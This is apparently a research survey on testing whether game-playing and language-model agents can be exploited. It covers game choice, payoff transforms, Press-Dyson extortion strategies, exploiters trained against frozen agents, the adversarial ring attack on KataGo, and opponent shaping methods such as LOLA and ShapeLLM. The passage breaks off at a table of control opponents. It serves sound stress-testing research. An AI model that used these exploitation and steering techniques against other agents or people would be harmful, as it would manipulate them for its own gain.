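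Steering and learning take time, so the game needs enough rounds. Suppose a tested agent plays heads 60% of the time. An exploiter who tallies its moves has a 75% chance of seeing more heads than tails after 11 rounds, and an 85% chance after 25. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, the models played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and 150 rounds of an inspection game, in which one player can break a rule and the other can give up some payoff to check. Over 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, luck alone typically moves the average payoff by about 0.13 in either direction, so a tester needs several such matches. One-round games are unsuitable because they show how an agent treats a stranger, but not whether an opponent can steer it.

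Whether players see their payoffs during play changes what the game tests. An agent that sees them can notice that it is losing without understanding its opponent, while an agent that doesn't has to judge from the opponent's behaviour. The two-table game of Alon and colleagues suits a test of private information only if the payoffs stay hidden. Otherwise, the column player could identify the table as soon as play reached a cell where the tables differ. Payoffs can't be hidden in matching pennies, since both players know the table and see both coins. Some studies use both conditions. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes repeated games in which the agents know the payoff table and others in which they must learn it from their own noisy payoffs.

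Results are easier to interpret when both players have the same role, as in the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors, because a difference in payoffs can't be due to the roles. In the ultimatum game, a proposer often does well simply by moving first. Zero-sum games can also favour one role. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand even when both play perfectly. The usual remedy is to have each pair swap roles and average the results.

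The last property, low familiarity, matters mainly for language models. Their training text contains many discussions of rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may answer well from memory. A table of random payoffs avoids this problem because it has no published answer.

### The candidates compared

The table below includes Kuhn poker and the Stag Hunt. In Kuhn poker, each of two players puts in one unit and is dealt a jack, queen or king. They can then check or bet, and a player facing a bet can call or fold. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0.

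The last two rows are collections of simulated social settings. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, in which groups of trained agents interact in small game worlds. In Concordia, language-model agents describe what they try to do, and a "game master" program decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that used Concordia.

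| Game | Kind | Baseline | What a tester can learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Zero-sum | Value of 0 | Whether an opponent can predict the agent | Two actions separate few levels of reasoning |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Zero-sum | Value of 0 | The same, with levels 0 to 2 giving different moves | Very familiar to language models |
| Kuhn poker | Zero-sum | Value depends on the seat | How the agent copes with bluffs and private information | The luck of the cards means many hands |
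| Prisoner's dilemma, repeated | Mixed-motive | Security level and mutual cooperation | Whether the agent stops rewarding a defector and keeps rewarding a reciprocator | Reveals little about depth of reasoning |
| Chicken, repeated | Mixed-motive | Security level and mutual swerving | Whether the agent gives in to threats | Giving in may be the best response |
| Stag Hunt, repeated | Mixed-motive | 4 for each player | Whether the agent accepts helpful steering | No opponent profits from harming the agent |
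| Ultimatum, repeated | Mixed-motive | A chosen fair split | Whether the agent rejects low offers, and whether an opponent can wear it down | Seats are unequal |
| Trust game, repeated | Mixed-motive | The investor's untouched stake | Whether a few generous returns lure the agent into sending more | Only the investor can lose its stake |
| Item division | Mixed-motive | Nash bargaining solution | Whether the agent falls for bluffs about what items are worth | A failed deal may reflect confusion or toughness |
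| Melting Pot | All kinds | Results of other agents | How the agent does among unfamiliar groups | Many possible causes for one bad score |
| Concordia | Mixed-motive | Share of cooperative play | Whether the agent finds shared gains through conversation | Measures cooperation better than loss |

The Stag Hunt is a control. In this example, the tested agent predicts its partner's next choice from a tally of past choices, which starts with one imaginary hare. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 75% likely to do so too. A patient partner can hunt the stag alone for three rounds, so that three of the four choices in the tally are stag, and the agent then joins in. The partner gives up 9 points over those three rounds and gains 1 point in every later round, so it breaks even after round 12. The agent gets 3 points in each of the first three rounds and 4 in each round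 after that. The partner has deliberately changed the agent's beliefs for its own benefit, and both are better off. A test that flags this as exploitation is detecting influence rather than harm.

A sensible minimum is therefore three games: a generated zero-sum table to measure exploitability; a repeated game, such as the ultimatum game, in which a player who refuses an offer gives up a payoff; and the Stag Hunt, to check whether the agent suspects exploitation where there is none.

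### Changing the conflict but not the game

Poker and the prisoner's dilemma differ in their rules, number of actions and familiarity to the agent, as well as in their degree of conflict. A cleaner comparison keeps the rules fixed and changes only what the players want. If the original payoffs are X for one player and Y for the other, the tester can reward the first player with X + λY and the second with Y + λX, where λ is a number between −1 and 1. At λ = 0, the game is unchanged. At λ = 1, both players want the highest combined payoff, and at λ = −1, each wants to be as far ahead of the other as possible.

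Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the method gives a player these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + λ |

Cooperating is the better reply to a cooperator when 3 + 3λ > 5, or λ > 2/3, and to a defector when 5λ > 1 + λ, or λ > 1/4. Defection is therefore always best when λ is below 1/4, and cooperation is always best when λ is above 2/3. Between these values, each player wants to do the opposite of the other, so the game is Chicken. At λ = 0.5, the payoffs are 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 4.5 for mutual cooperation, 2.5 for cooperating with a defector and 1.5 for mutual defection.

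At λ = −1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both pay 0, and a lone defector takes 5 from the cooperator. The game is now zero-sum, and defecting is the best reply to either move. Each player's payoff equals their original payoff minus their opponent's, so an evaluator who scores agents only by this gap has turned a mixed-motive test into a zero-sum one, even if the agents still see the original table. Always-defect then ranks above tit-for-tat, although two tit-for-tat players earn three times as much in the original game as two defectors.

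The method can produce poor zero-sum tests. At λ = −1, the prisoner's dilemma is one because a player needs no insight to keep defecting. Every symmetric game with two actions has this problem. The payoff gap in such a game is f(own action) − f(other's action), as in the proof about unbeatable strategies, so the action with the higher f is always best.

A tester can avoid this by building the game from two parts, because

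X + λY = (1 + λ)(X + Y)/2 + (1 − λ)(X − Y)/2.

Suppose each player's score is their own payoff plus λ times their opponent's. This score combines a common interest with a pure conflict, and λ sets their weights. The tester can therefore pick a conflict that rewards prediction and add a shared interest to it. For example, suppose the winner of rock-paper-scissors gets 2, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 in a tie. At λ = −1, this is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with doubled stakes. At λ = 0, both players have a reason to avoid ties, because two players who choose at random average 2/3 each per round, while two who take turns winning average 1.

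The main precedent is *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024). It used Deal or No Deal, a negotiation in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each player knows only its own values for the items. The players exchange messages and then submit private claims, and both get nothing if the claims are incompatible. The researchers ran the game at λ = 0, 1 and −1. In each round of training, two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, played 500 games, and the researchers then trained the model on the dialogues with above-average scores.

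Over ten rounds, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 at λ = 0 and from 0.7 to 12.1 at λ = 1. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the maximum was 10 at λ = 0 and 19 at λ = 1. Reporting the original X and Y at every setting would avoid the problem. At λ = −1, the average score of two copies is zero however well they play, so the researchers tested the model against GPT-4 instead and found no improvement. The model had learned to submit the items its opponent should receive. Two copies making the same mistake could still reach a deal, but this didn't work with other opponents.

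Deal or No Deal is also much less interesting at λ = −1. A player who claims everything can't score below zero, because either the claims clash or that player gets all the items. A player who would come out behind in a deal does better by blocking it, so two well-informed players have no reason to agree on anything but a tie. At λ = 0, most of the improvement came from completing more deals, not negotiating better ones, as the share of games that ended in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Testers should report the agreement rate separately from the payoffs in completed deals.

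### Zero-sum games with three or more players

The minimax theorem guarantees a player a minimum expected payoff against a single opponent whose interests are exactly opposed to the player's own. With three players, two may have interests in common even when the payoffs add up to zero.

Suppose three players each show heads or tails. Nothing happens if all three match. Otherwise the odd one out pays one unit to each of the others. If all three mix evenly, each expects zero and none can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if the other two players always show heads, an agent that still mixes evenly is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 a round. This can happen without any agreement between the other two, because they may just share a habit.

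An observant agent could switch to heads. If the other two instead toss a coin in secret before each round and both show the side it lands on, the agent loses 1 a round on average whatever it does. The equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees an average of only −1 a round, compared with zero in matching pennies.

Requiring payoffs to add up to zero restricts a game very little once there are three players. For example, if we add a bank to the prisoner's dilemma that makes no choices and pays out whatever the two players earn, the three payoffs add up to zero, but the two players still face the same dilemma.

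The same limit affects training. Liao and colleagues note that self-play is theoretically guaranteed to reach optimal strategies only in certain two-player zero-sum games. Exploitability scores therefore belong in two-player games. In larger groups, a tester can keep the other players the same and report how well the agent does among them, but the result applies only to that group.

### Disguised and generated games

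A model that has memorised a game's solution may look hard to exploit until the payoffs change. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. The model solved named textbook games perfectly. They then gave it unnamed zero-sum tables with random payoffs and asked for a strategy for each player. They counted a table as solved if at least one of four answers had an exploitability below 0.10, on a scale adjusted for the size of the payoffs. The model solved 34% of tables with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the two-action rate to 10%.

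This is good evidence that success on named games can come from memory, though it leaves open how far a much larger model's performance would drop. Some failures may also come from the required answer format, since a bigger model in the same study, Qwen3-32B, gave valid answers only 8% of the time. A tester should count invalid answers separately from exploitable ones.

In the same study, a rule that picks the action with the best worst case solved 72% of the random two-action tables, because many of them need no mixing. A table has a safe single action for each player when some entry is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. If all the payoffs differ, each of the four entries in a two-by-two table has a 1/6 chance of meeting this condition, and at most one can meet it, so two thirds of random two-by-two tables have such an entry. With five actions per player, only about 4%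 do. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can be unpredictable should discard tables with such an entry.

Nie and colleagues also prove a result about small changes to payoffs. If no payoff changes by more than 0.1, the NashConv of a given pair of strategies changes by at most 0.2, but the solution a solver reports can jump to a completely different strategy. It is therefore safer to score an agent by how much it could lose than by how closely it matches a published solution.

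The tester can also generate mixed-motive games. For a new prisoner's dilemma, the tester draws four payoffs and assigns them, from highest to lowest, to lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation. Twice the payoff for mutual cooperation should exceed the sum of the highest and lowest payoffs, or the players would do at least as well by taking turns to exploit each other. The payoffs 11, 8, 4 and 1 meet this condition and give a security level of 4 instead of 1. Against a partner who never forgives a defection, cooperating then does at least as well as defecting once the chance of another round reaches 3/7, compared with 1/2 for the original payoffs.

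A tester can also keep the payoffs and change the story, but the new story may affect how the agent behaves as well as whether it recalls the game. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares several framings of one prisoner's dilemma payoff table and reports statistically significant differences in payoffs and cooperation between some of them. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) presents repeated games as a chief executive's business decisions and checks whether the action labels and the order of the prompt affect the results. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always labels the actions A and B in that order, and lists this as an unresolved weakness. With fixed labels, a model's preference for the letter A could be mistaken for a preference for cooperation. Using several stories and shuffling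 the labels between matches is safer than relying on a single version.

Disguising a task may not hide that it is a game. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a model's internal activity while it plays against tit-for-tat and finds recurring traces of words such as "strategy" and "some players". The model seems to have recognised an economic game, so new payoffs are a better safeguard than a new story alone.

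### What recent suites chose

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) deliberately keeps the classic games, arguing that they have established baselines, isolate particular social skills and allow comparison with decades of human experiments. The suite has 24 games in four levels of six: one-round games for two players, repeated games for two, group games, and games with private information or hidden roles. Each language model plays 50 matches against every type of opponent, both with and without messages. Besides other models, the opponents include tit-for-tat, always-defect and a random player. The suite records each model's actions, stated reasons and messages, and a second language model rates the reasons and messages.

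The fixed opponents let a tester measure both a model's losses to a defector and its gains with a reciprocator. But none of them searches for the model's weaknesses, so a good score is weak evidence of how the model would fare against a determined exploiter. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has a known length of ten rounds, and Xie and colleagues describe a match in which a model defected only in the last one. The suite also includes Kuhn poker, which is zero-sum in its two-player form despite the "mixed-motive" label, so its scores need a different baseline from the rest.

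*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms* takes the opposite view of classic games and uses one new game and three altered ones. In each game, every level of reasoning up to a chosen limit must lead to a different move. In the simplest, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points. Naming exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and naming exactly 1 less earns a bonus of 8. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and names 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, which earns 92. The best reply to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The other altered games are an auction in which losers also pay their bids and a bargaining game in which both players name the share they want.

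A model could succeed at the number game by repeatedly subtracting 2, without thinking about an opponent. The new game, Ring 11–20, prevents this. Five players sit in a ring, and each names a number from 1 to 20. Naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour earns 10 extra points, and naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbour earns 3. If both neighbours are one level lower, the best moves from level 0 upwards are 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13, and then the sequence repeats. A model that is only continuing a pattern will miss the upward jumps. The researchers either describe the opponent's level to the model or show it 30 of the opponent's past moves.

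These games measure depth well, but an exploiter may have other advantages too. The agent submits a single move and never faces an opponent that adapts to it, so it can't retaliate or notice that someone is steering it. A tester could first use these games to find the depth at which an agent starts to fail, then build an exploiter one level deeper for a repeated game.

Melting Pot and Concordia test whether agents still behave well with players they haven't met. In Melting Pot, agents may train under a setting's rules but meet the "background population", the other players in that setting, only in the test. The original suite had games for 2 to 16 players, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded it to more than 50 settings and 250 test scenarios. Its main score is the tested agents' average payoff, because the total payoff of all players is always zero in zero-sum settings. It also suggests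 tracking the background players' payoffs, which would show whether the tested agents did well by making the others worse off.

The Concordia contest applied the same separation to language models. Its five settings were a reality show, choosing a pub, haggling, forming a state and organising workers. Contestants wrote only the program around a language model, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. The organisers held back some scenarios for the final evaluation. In "visitor" scenarios, one copy of the tested agent joined a group of other players and had to fit in with its customs. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent formed the majority and faced a few outsiders.

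A resident scenario with uncooperative outsiders comes closest to an exploitation test. But Smith and colleagues designed their scenarios so that an agent does well if and only if it takes up opportunities for mutual gain. They score it by the proportion of players that cooperate with one another, partly to avoid comparing players' welfare. This score doesn't measure how the players divided the gains, so an agent that accepts a bad deal may score as well as one that holds out for a fair deal. To test for exploitation with these scenarios, a tester would need to report each player's payoff and add an outsider trained to take as much as it can.

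## Building the more sophisticated opponent

A tester can program an opponent to reason about the tested agent, have it play a strategy that mathematically enforces an unequal share, train it against a frozen copy of the agent, or train it to influence what the agent learns. These opponents find different weaknesses, but any of them can fail to exploit a weak agent and so make it look safe.

### Adding levels of reasoning

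*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) measures the benefit of each extra level of reasoning by simulating players that differ in how deeply they can model an opponent. The paper's "orders of theory of mind" correspond to the levels in the matching-pennies example.

The level-0 player keeps a probability for each action the opponent might take and plays the best reply. Suppose it expects rock with probability 50%, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Playing rock then has an expected payoff of −0.1, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2, so it plays paper. After each game it moves its probabilities towards the action it has just seen. A *learning speed* between 0 and 1 sets the size of this step. At 0 the player never learns, and at 1 it remembers only the last game.

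A level-1 player also predicts how a level-0 opponent would respond to its own past moves, and it tracks its confidence in these predictions as a number c between 0 and 1. With learning speed λ, c becomes λ + (1 − λ)c after a correct prediction and (1 − λ)c after a wrong one. When c is low, the player falls back on the level-0 method. Higher-level players add deeper predictions in the same way, but they gain confidence in a deeper prediction only if it was right and every shallower one was wrong.

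De Weerd and colleagues used four zero-sum games. The first three were rock-paper-scissors and two versions of it with five actions. Each action loses to one other action in the first version and to two in the second. In the fourth game, Limited Bidding, both players start with tokens numbered 1 to 5. Each round, they each play one token and the higher token wins. Players can't reuse tokens. The table shows how the deeper player did against an opponent one level below it.

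| Levels | Rock-paper-scissors | Five actions, one winning reply | Five actions, two winning replies | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | Ahead if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Ahead, by slightly less | Ahead in most cases | Ahead if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| 2 against 1 | Ahead, by slightly less | Ahead | Ahead if its learning speed is above 0.7 | Ahead if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
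| 3 against 2 | Slightly ahead | Slightly ahead | Depends on the opponent's learning speed | Barely ahead |
| 4 against 3 | The faster learner wins | The faster learner wins | Usually the faster learner wins | No advantage |

The first two levels clearly helped, the third added little, and the fourth added almost nothing. The researchers had suspected that three actions left too little room for deep reasoning, but the gains faded with five actions too. They attribute this to the level-2 opponent repeatedly changing its strategy, which the level-3 player struggles to keep up with. Once the level-3 player settles into level-2 play, none of the opponent's predictions come true, so the opponent loses confidence in all of them and returns to level-0 play. The level-3 player responds with level-1 play, which the opponent recognises and counters.

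In Devaine and colleagues' hide-and-seek simulations, by contrast, the deeper player won at every level up to 4. The point at which more depth stops helping seems to depend on how the players learn, so a tester should measure it for each exploiter, for example by running the exploiter against simulated players of known depth before it meets the tested agent.

An exploiter of this kind works only if the tested agent is predictable. Gains were smaller in the game with two winning replies, because a player with two equally good moves is harder to predict. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that a shallow player could protect itself by choosing actions with probabilities proportional to their expected payoffs, instead of always taking the best one. Albrecht and Stone warn that a model can be very unreliable if it leaves out the parts of the history that the other agent responds to. An agent could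 therefore beat a level-2 exploiter simply because the exploiter tracks the wrong parts of the history.

### More depth in negotiation

The effect of depth is less straightforward when the players also have something to gain together. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) describes negotiation simulations in which level-1 players offered better trades than level-0 players and level-2 players did better still, with diminishing returns after that. This pattern resembles the zero-sum one, but it changes when the players can make counteroffers.

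Colored Trails is a common test bed for such negotiations. Two players start in the middle of a board of coloured tiles, and each has coloured chips and a goal tile that the other player doesn't know. To step onto a tile, a player must give up a chip of the same colour, so a trade can bring both players closer to their goals. A level-0 player learns only which offers tend to succeed. A level-1 player uses the other's offers to infer its goal. A level-2 player also considers what the other player can infer from its own offers, so it can signal its goal or disguise it.

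With alternating offers, two level-0 players who never adjust their offers can deadlock. A level-1 player prevents this by finding a trade that its partner will accept, but a level-0 partner then gets the larger share, and does best when it never adjusts its offers. A level-2 player does no better than a level-1 player against a level-0 partner, but it gains an advantage over a level-1 partner. Two level-2 players divide the gains fairly evenly.

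An opponent that reasons more deeply does not always exploit the tested agent in a mixed-motive game. If the agent comes out ahead of a level-1 negotiator, it may have resisted sophisticated reasoning, or it may just have repeated the same demand until the other side gave in. A level-2 negotiator is a better test. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (2022) reports that deeper reasoning helps little when the setting hardly changes, because a player without it can learn what works from experience. The tester should therefore vary the board, or its equivalent, between matches.

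### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

An exploiter may not need to model its victim at all. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce this relation between the average payoffs:

own payoff − 1 = χ × (other's payoff − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ (the Greek letter chi) is the extortion factor. At χ = 3, the extorter gains three points above mutual defection for every point the victim gains. The extorter needs to remember only the previous round. The following strategy enforces χ = 3 with the payoffs used so far:

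| Previous round | Chance that the extorter now cooperates | (Own payoff − 1) − 3 × (other's payoff − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 13/26 | −13 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

The proof depends on how often the extorter switches between cooperation and defection. It switches to defection with probability 4/26 after mutual cooperation and 13/26 after cooperating alone. It switches back with probability 7/26 after defecting against a cooperator, and never after mutual defection. In any match, the numbers of switches in the two directions differ by at most one. Over a long match, therefore, 4 times the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, plus 13 times the share in which only the extorter cooperates, must equal 7 times the share in which only the victim cooperates. The last column of the table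 then averages zero, which is the enforced relation. The proof doesn't depend on the victim's strategy, so the relation holds however the victim plays.

Suppose the victim always cooperates, and let c be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates too. Then 4c = 7(1 − c), so c = 7/11. The victim gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 in 7/11 of the rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The victim's average is well above its security level of 1 but more than a point below the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

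The same calculation for other extortion factors gives these averages against a victim that always cooperates:

| χ | Extorter's cooperation rate | Victim's payoff | Extorter's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.25 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| 16 | 40% | 1.2 | 4.2 |

At χ = 1, the rule becomes tit-for-tat if the extorter responds as strongly as the probabilities allow. A tester can therefore gradually turn a fair partner into a harsh one by raising χ alone. The payoffs in the last row match those of the exploiter in the earlier examples, which cooperated in 40% of rounds.

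Both payoffs rise together along the enforced line, so a victim that cares only about its own payoff does best by cooperating fully. Press and Dyson conclude that an "evolutionary" player, which adjusts towards whatever earns it more, should give in. They argue that only a player with a theory of mind about the extorter can do better, and they compare its position to an ultimatum game. As in the earlier example, the extorter loses more than the victim when the victim refuses (2.73 a round against 0.91 at χ = 3), but this gives the victim leverage only if the extorter can notice the refusal and change its demand.

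Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion by matching participants with either an extortionate program or a generous one. The extortionate programs earned more than each of their human opponents but less than the generous programs earned. This was because participants punished extortion by withholding full cooperation, even though doing so lowered their own payoffs. A tester should report both comparisons, because the first alone would make the participants look more exploitable than they were.

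The experiment also illustrates a problem with using a fixed extorter. The program never lowers χ, so an agent that holds out for a better deal just gets a lower score. To give refusal a chance to work, the tester can let χ fall whenever the agent's cooperation drops, and check separately whether the agent holds out against the fixed version.

Extorters also do badly against each other. The Aperiodical, a mathematics news site, notes that two of them end up defecting constantly, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection (the last row of the strategy table). *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything (2012)* finds that such strategies don't last in an evolving population. ("Zero determinant" refers to the algebra behind the original proof.) Low payoffs are therefore expected when a tester pairs two copies of an extorter,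 and don't indicate a bug. The match does need to be long, though, because the enforced relation describes long-run averages and the extorter may lose many individual rounds.

Press and Dyson also show that a player can fix the other's average payoff. For example, cooperating with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 after the four outcomes, in the order of the strategy table, holds any opponent to an average of 2. This strategy can't be used to rank agents, because they all get the same score against it. But it is good for checking the test software, since an average far from 2 over a long match means the code has a bug.

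### Training an exploiter against a frozen agent

An extorter uses a weakness in the structure of the game. To find a weakness in a particular agent, the tester can stop the agent from learning and then search for an opponent that beats it. In small games, a program can calculate the best response exactly. In larger games, the tester has to use the best opponent the search finds.

One of the simplest methods is *local best response*, which Lisý and Bowling (2017) introduced for poker in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. The exploiter is given the frozen agent's strategy for every possible hand, so it can infer from the agent's bets which hands are likely. It then calculates the expected winnings from each action it could take, accounting for the chance that a bet makes the agent fold and assuming that nobody bets again afterwards. It takes the action with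 the highest expected winnings and repeats the calculation at its next turn.

Kuhn poker shows how much the exploiter gains from knowing the agent's strategy. Suppose the exploiter holds the queen and the agent bets. Folding loses 1 unit, while calling wins or loses 2. If the agent bets with every king and never with a jack, the exploiter should fold. If the agent bets with every jack as well, a bet is equally likely to mean a king or a jack, so calling breaks even on average. The exploiter should call whenever more than a quarter of the agent's bets are bluffs. An opponent who didn't know the agent's strategy would need many hands to estimate that proportion.

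Lisý and Bowling applied local best response to leading programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, designed to approximate an equilibrium. The programs lost more to it than they would have lost by folding every hand. Always folding loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, an average of 0.75 big blinds a hand. Local best response looks only one action ahead, yet it exposed weaknesses that had been hidden by the programs' strong results against other programs.

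Local best response relies on features of poker such as calling and showing cards. The method of Timbers and colleagues needs less knowledge of the game. It trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring, and combines the network with a search through possible future moves. The exploiter practises against the frozen agent, which forms part of its environment, until it has learned a good response. The method can therefore be used in games for which nobody has written a special-purpose exploiter, but an exploiter that does poorly may not have trained enough.

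### Why a failed search proves little

Suppose the tested agent plays strategy x in a zero-sum game with value v. If the tester finds one particular opponent y, then

exploitability of x ≥ v − u(x, y),

where u(x, y) is the tested agent's expected payoff. The right-hand side is a lower bound because the best possible opponent does at least as much damage as y. A successful exploiter therefore proves that the agent is exploitable by at least that amount, while an unsuccessful one leaves open how much a better opponent could win.

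Suppose Even alternates between heads and tails in matching pennies. An exploiter that can choose only a fixed probability of heads averages zero, because Even shows each side half the time, so the tester would record a lower bound of zero on Even's exploitability. An exploiter that looks at the previous round predicts every later coin and wins nearly every time, so Even's true exploitability is close to 1 per round. More training wouldn't have helped the first exploiter, because it couldn't represent the winning strategy.

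DeepStack, a poker program from 2017, illustrates the difficulty. Local best response failed to exploit it and lost heavily. DeepStack clearly had fewer of the obvious weaknesses of earlier programs, but the result sets no upper limit on what a more capable exploiter could have won.

Even a positive result can be due to luck. Suppose a tester trains 100 exploiters and plays each for 100 rounds against an agent that mixes evenly in matching pennies. No exploiter has an advantage, but the luckiest will typically gain an average of about 0.25 a round. The tester should therefore choose the best exploiter on one set of matches and measure its winnings on another. Otherwise, the estimate may exceed the agent's true exploitability, so it can't serve as a lower bound.

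In a mixed-motive game, the opponent that earns the most may not do the most damage, as the game of chicken showed. The tester should therefore train one exploiter to maximize its own payoff and another to minimize the tested agent's payoff, and report both players' payoffs for each match.

### Exploiters that beat superhuman Go programs

The strongest evidence that a skilled agent can still be exploited comes from Go, a two-player zero-sum board game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents against a frozen version of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. When searching for a move, these opponents used KataGo's own neural network to predict KataGo's replies. They won almost every game against KataGo, although amateur human players could beat them.

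The most effective attack led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then threatened to capture the whole ring. KataGo failed to recognise the danger until it was too late. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts could learn to carry it out without a computer, so the exploiter had found a real weakness rather than a quirk of one match.

In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair this weakness. The first trained KataGo on positions from the known attack. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network. Some of the defended programs resisted the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them. Most of these attackers used variations of the same ring attack.

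Some of these defences would have looked successful if tested only against the old exploiter. The tester therefore needs to retrain the exploiter after any change to the tested agent, with at least as large a budget as before. The old exploiters are also worth keeping, since a later change could bring back a weakness that an earlier one removed.

These results apply most directly to an agent that stays fixed while the exploiter trains. If the agent learns between matches, the exploiter may be training against outdated behaviour. A learning agent has a different weakness, because its opponent can influence what it learns.

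### Steering a learner

An ordinary learning program treats its opponent as part of the environment. It works out which change to its own strategy would have earned more against the opponent's current behaviour, makes a small change in that direction and plays again. *Opponent shaping* also accounts for how the program's behaviour affects the opponent's next change. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) divides the methods into those that calculate this effect and those that learn it from experience.

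LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), introduced in 2018, is the best-known method of calculation. Let θ₁ be the settings that determine the shaper's strategy, θ₂ those of its opponent, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) the shaper's expected payoff. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase this payoff while treating θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the opponent's next learning step. That step depends on how the shaper plays, so the shaper can choose θ₁ partly to influence it. When two LOLA players trained together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they learned tit-for-tat, whereas ordinary learners tend to end up defecting.

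LOLA requires a model of how its opponent learns, and it looks only one learning step ahead. It also requires second derivatives, which measure how one player's parameters affect the direction of the other's updates, and these can be very noisy when estimated from play. A LOLA exploiter that assumes the wrong learning rule may fail against an agent that an opponent with the right rule could steer easily.

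M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), from 2022, learns from experience instead. It treats a series of matches as one larger game. The opponent updates its strategy between matches, and M-FOS learns which behaviour leads to the highest total payoff over the series. It can therefore accept a poor result in an early match if this changes the opponent's strategy in a way that increases M-FOS's payoff later.

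Matching pennies shows why the shaper should update only after it has watched several of the opponent's updates. Suppose Even learns between episodes of 20 rounds. It starts with an equal mix of heads and tails, then in each later episode plays whichever side Odd showed more often in the previous one. If Odd shows only heads in the first episode, it breaks even on average. But Even then plays heads throughout the second episode, and Odd wins all 20 rounds by showing tails. Both players switch sides in each later episode, so Odd wins an average of 80 units over five episodes.

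If Odd judged the first episode alone, showing only heads would look no better than mixing evenly, because the benefit appears only after Even has updated. Judging its play after all five episodes lets Odd connect its early choice with the later winnings.

Garcia Segura and colleagues use this arrangement in their method, ShapeLLM, and report that it also works between language models. Each trial has five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel. The ordinary learner updates after every episode, based on 100 rounds, while the shaper updates only at the end of the trial, after 500 rounds. The shaper receives the latest pair of moves and a running count of all the outcomes so far, but has no access to the learner's internal settings. The counts allow it to detect changes in the learner's behaviour.

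Shaping fails against an agent that doesn't learn during the test, so a frozen copy of the agent can serve as a control. The tester can run the same exploiter against this copy and against one that learns between episodes. If both lose equally, the exploiter has found a fixed weakness rather than steered the agent's learning. A larger loss for the learning copy is evidence of steering. Both copies need to start with the same strategy so that a difference in initial skill isn't mistaken for an effect of learning.

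A shaper can also fail because it was trained with a learner unlike the agent being tested. For example, a shaper trained to influence a fast learner may give up too early on a slow one. The tester should therefore try several learning speeds before concluding that an agent resists steering.

### Control opponents

A bad score against an exploiter could mean that the agent plays badly against everyone. Every test therefore needs opponents without the advantage the tester wants to study, and four are usually enough.

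| Control | How it plays | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
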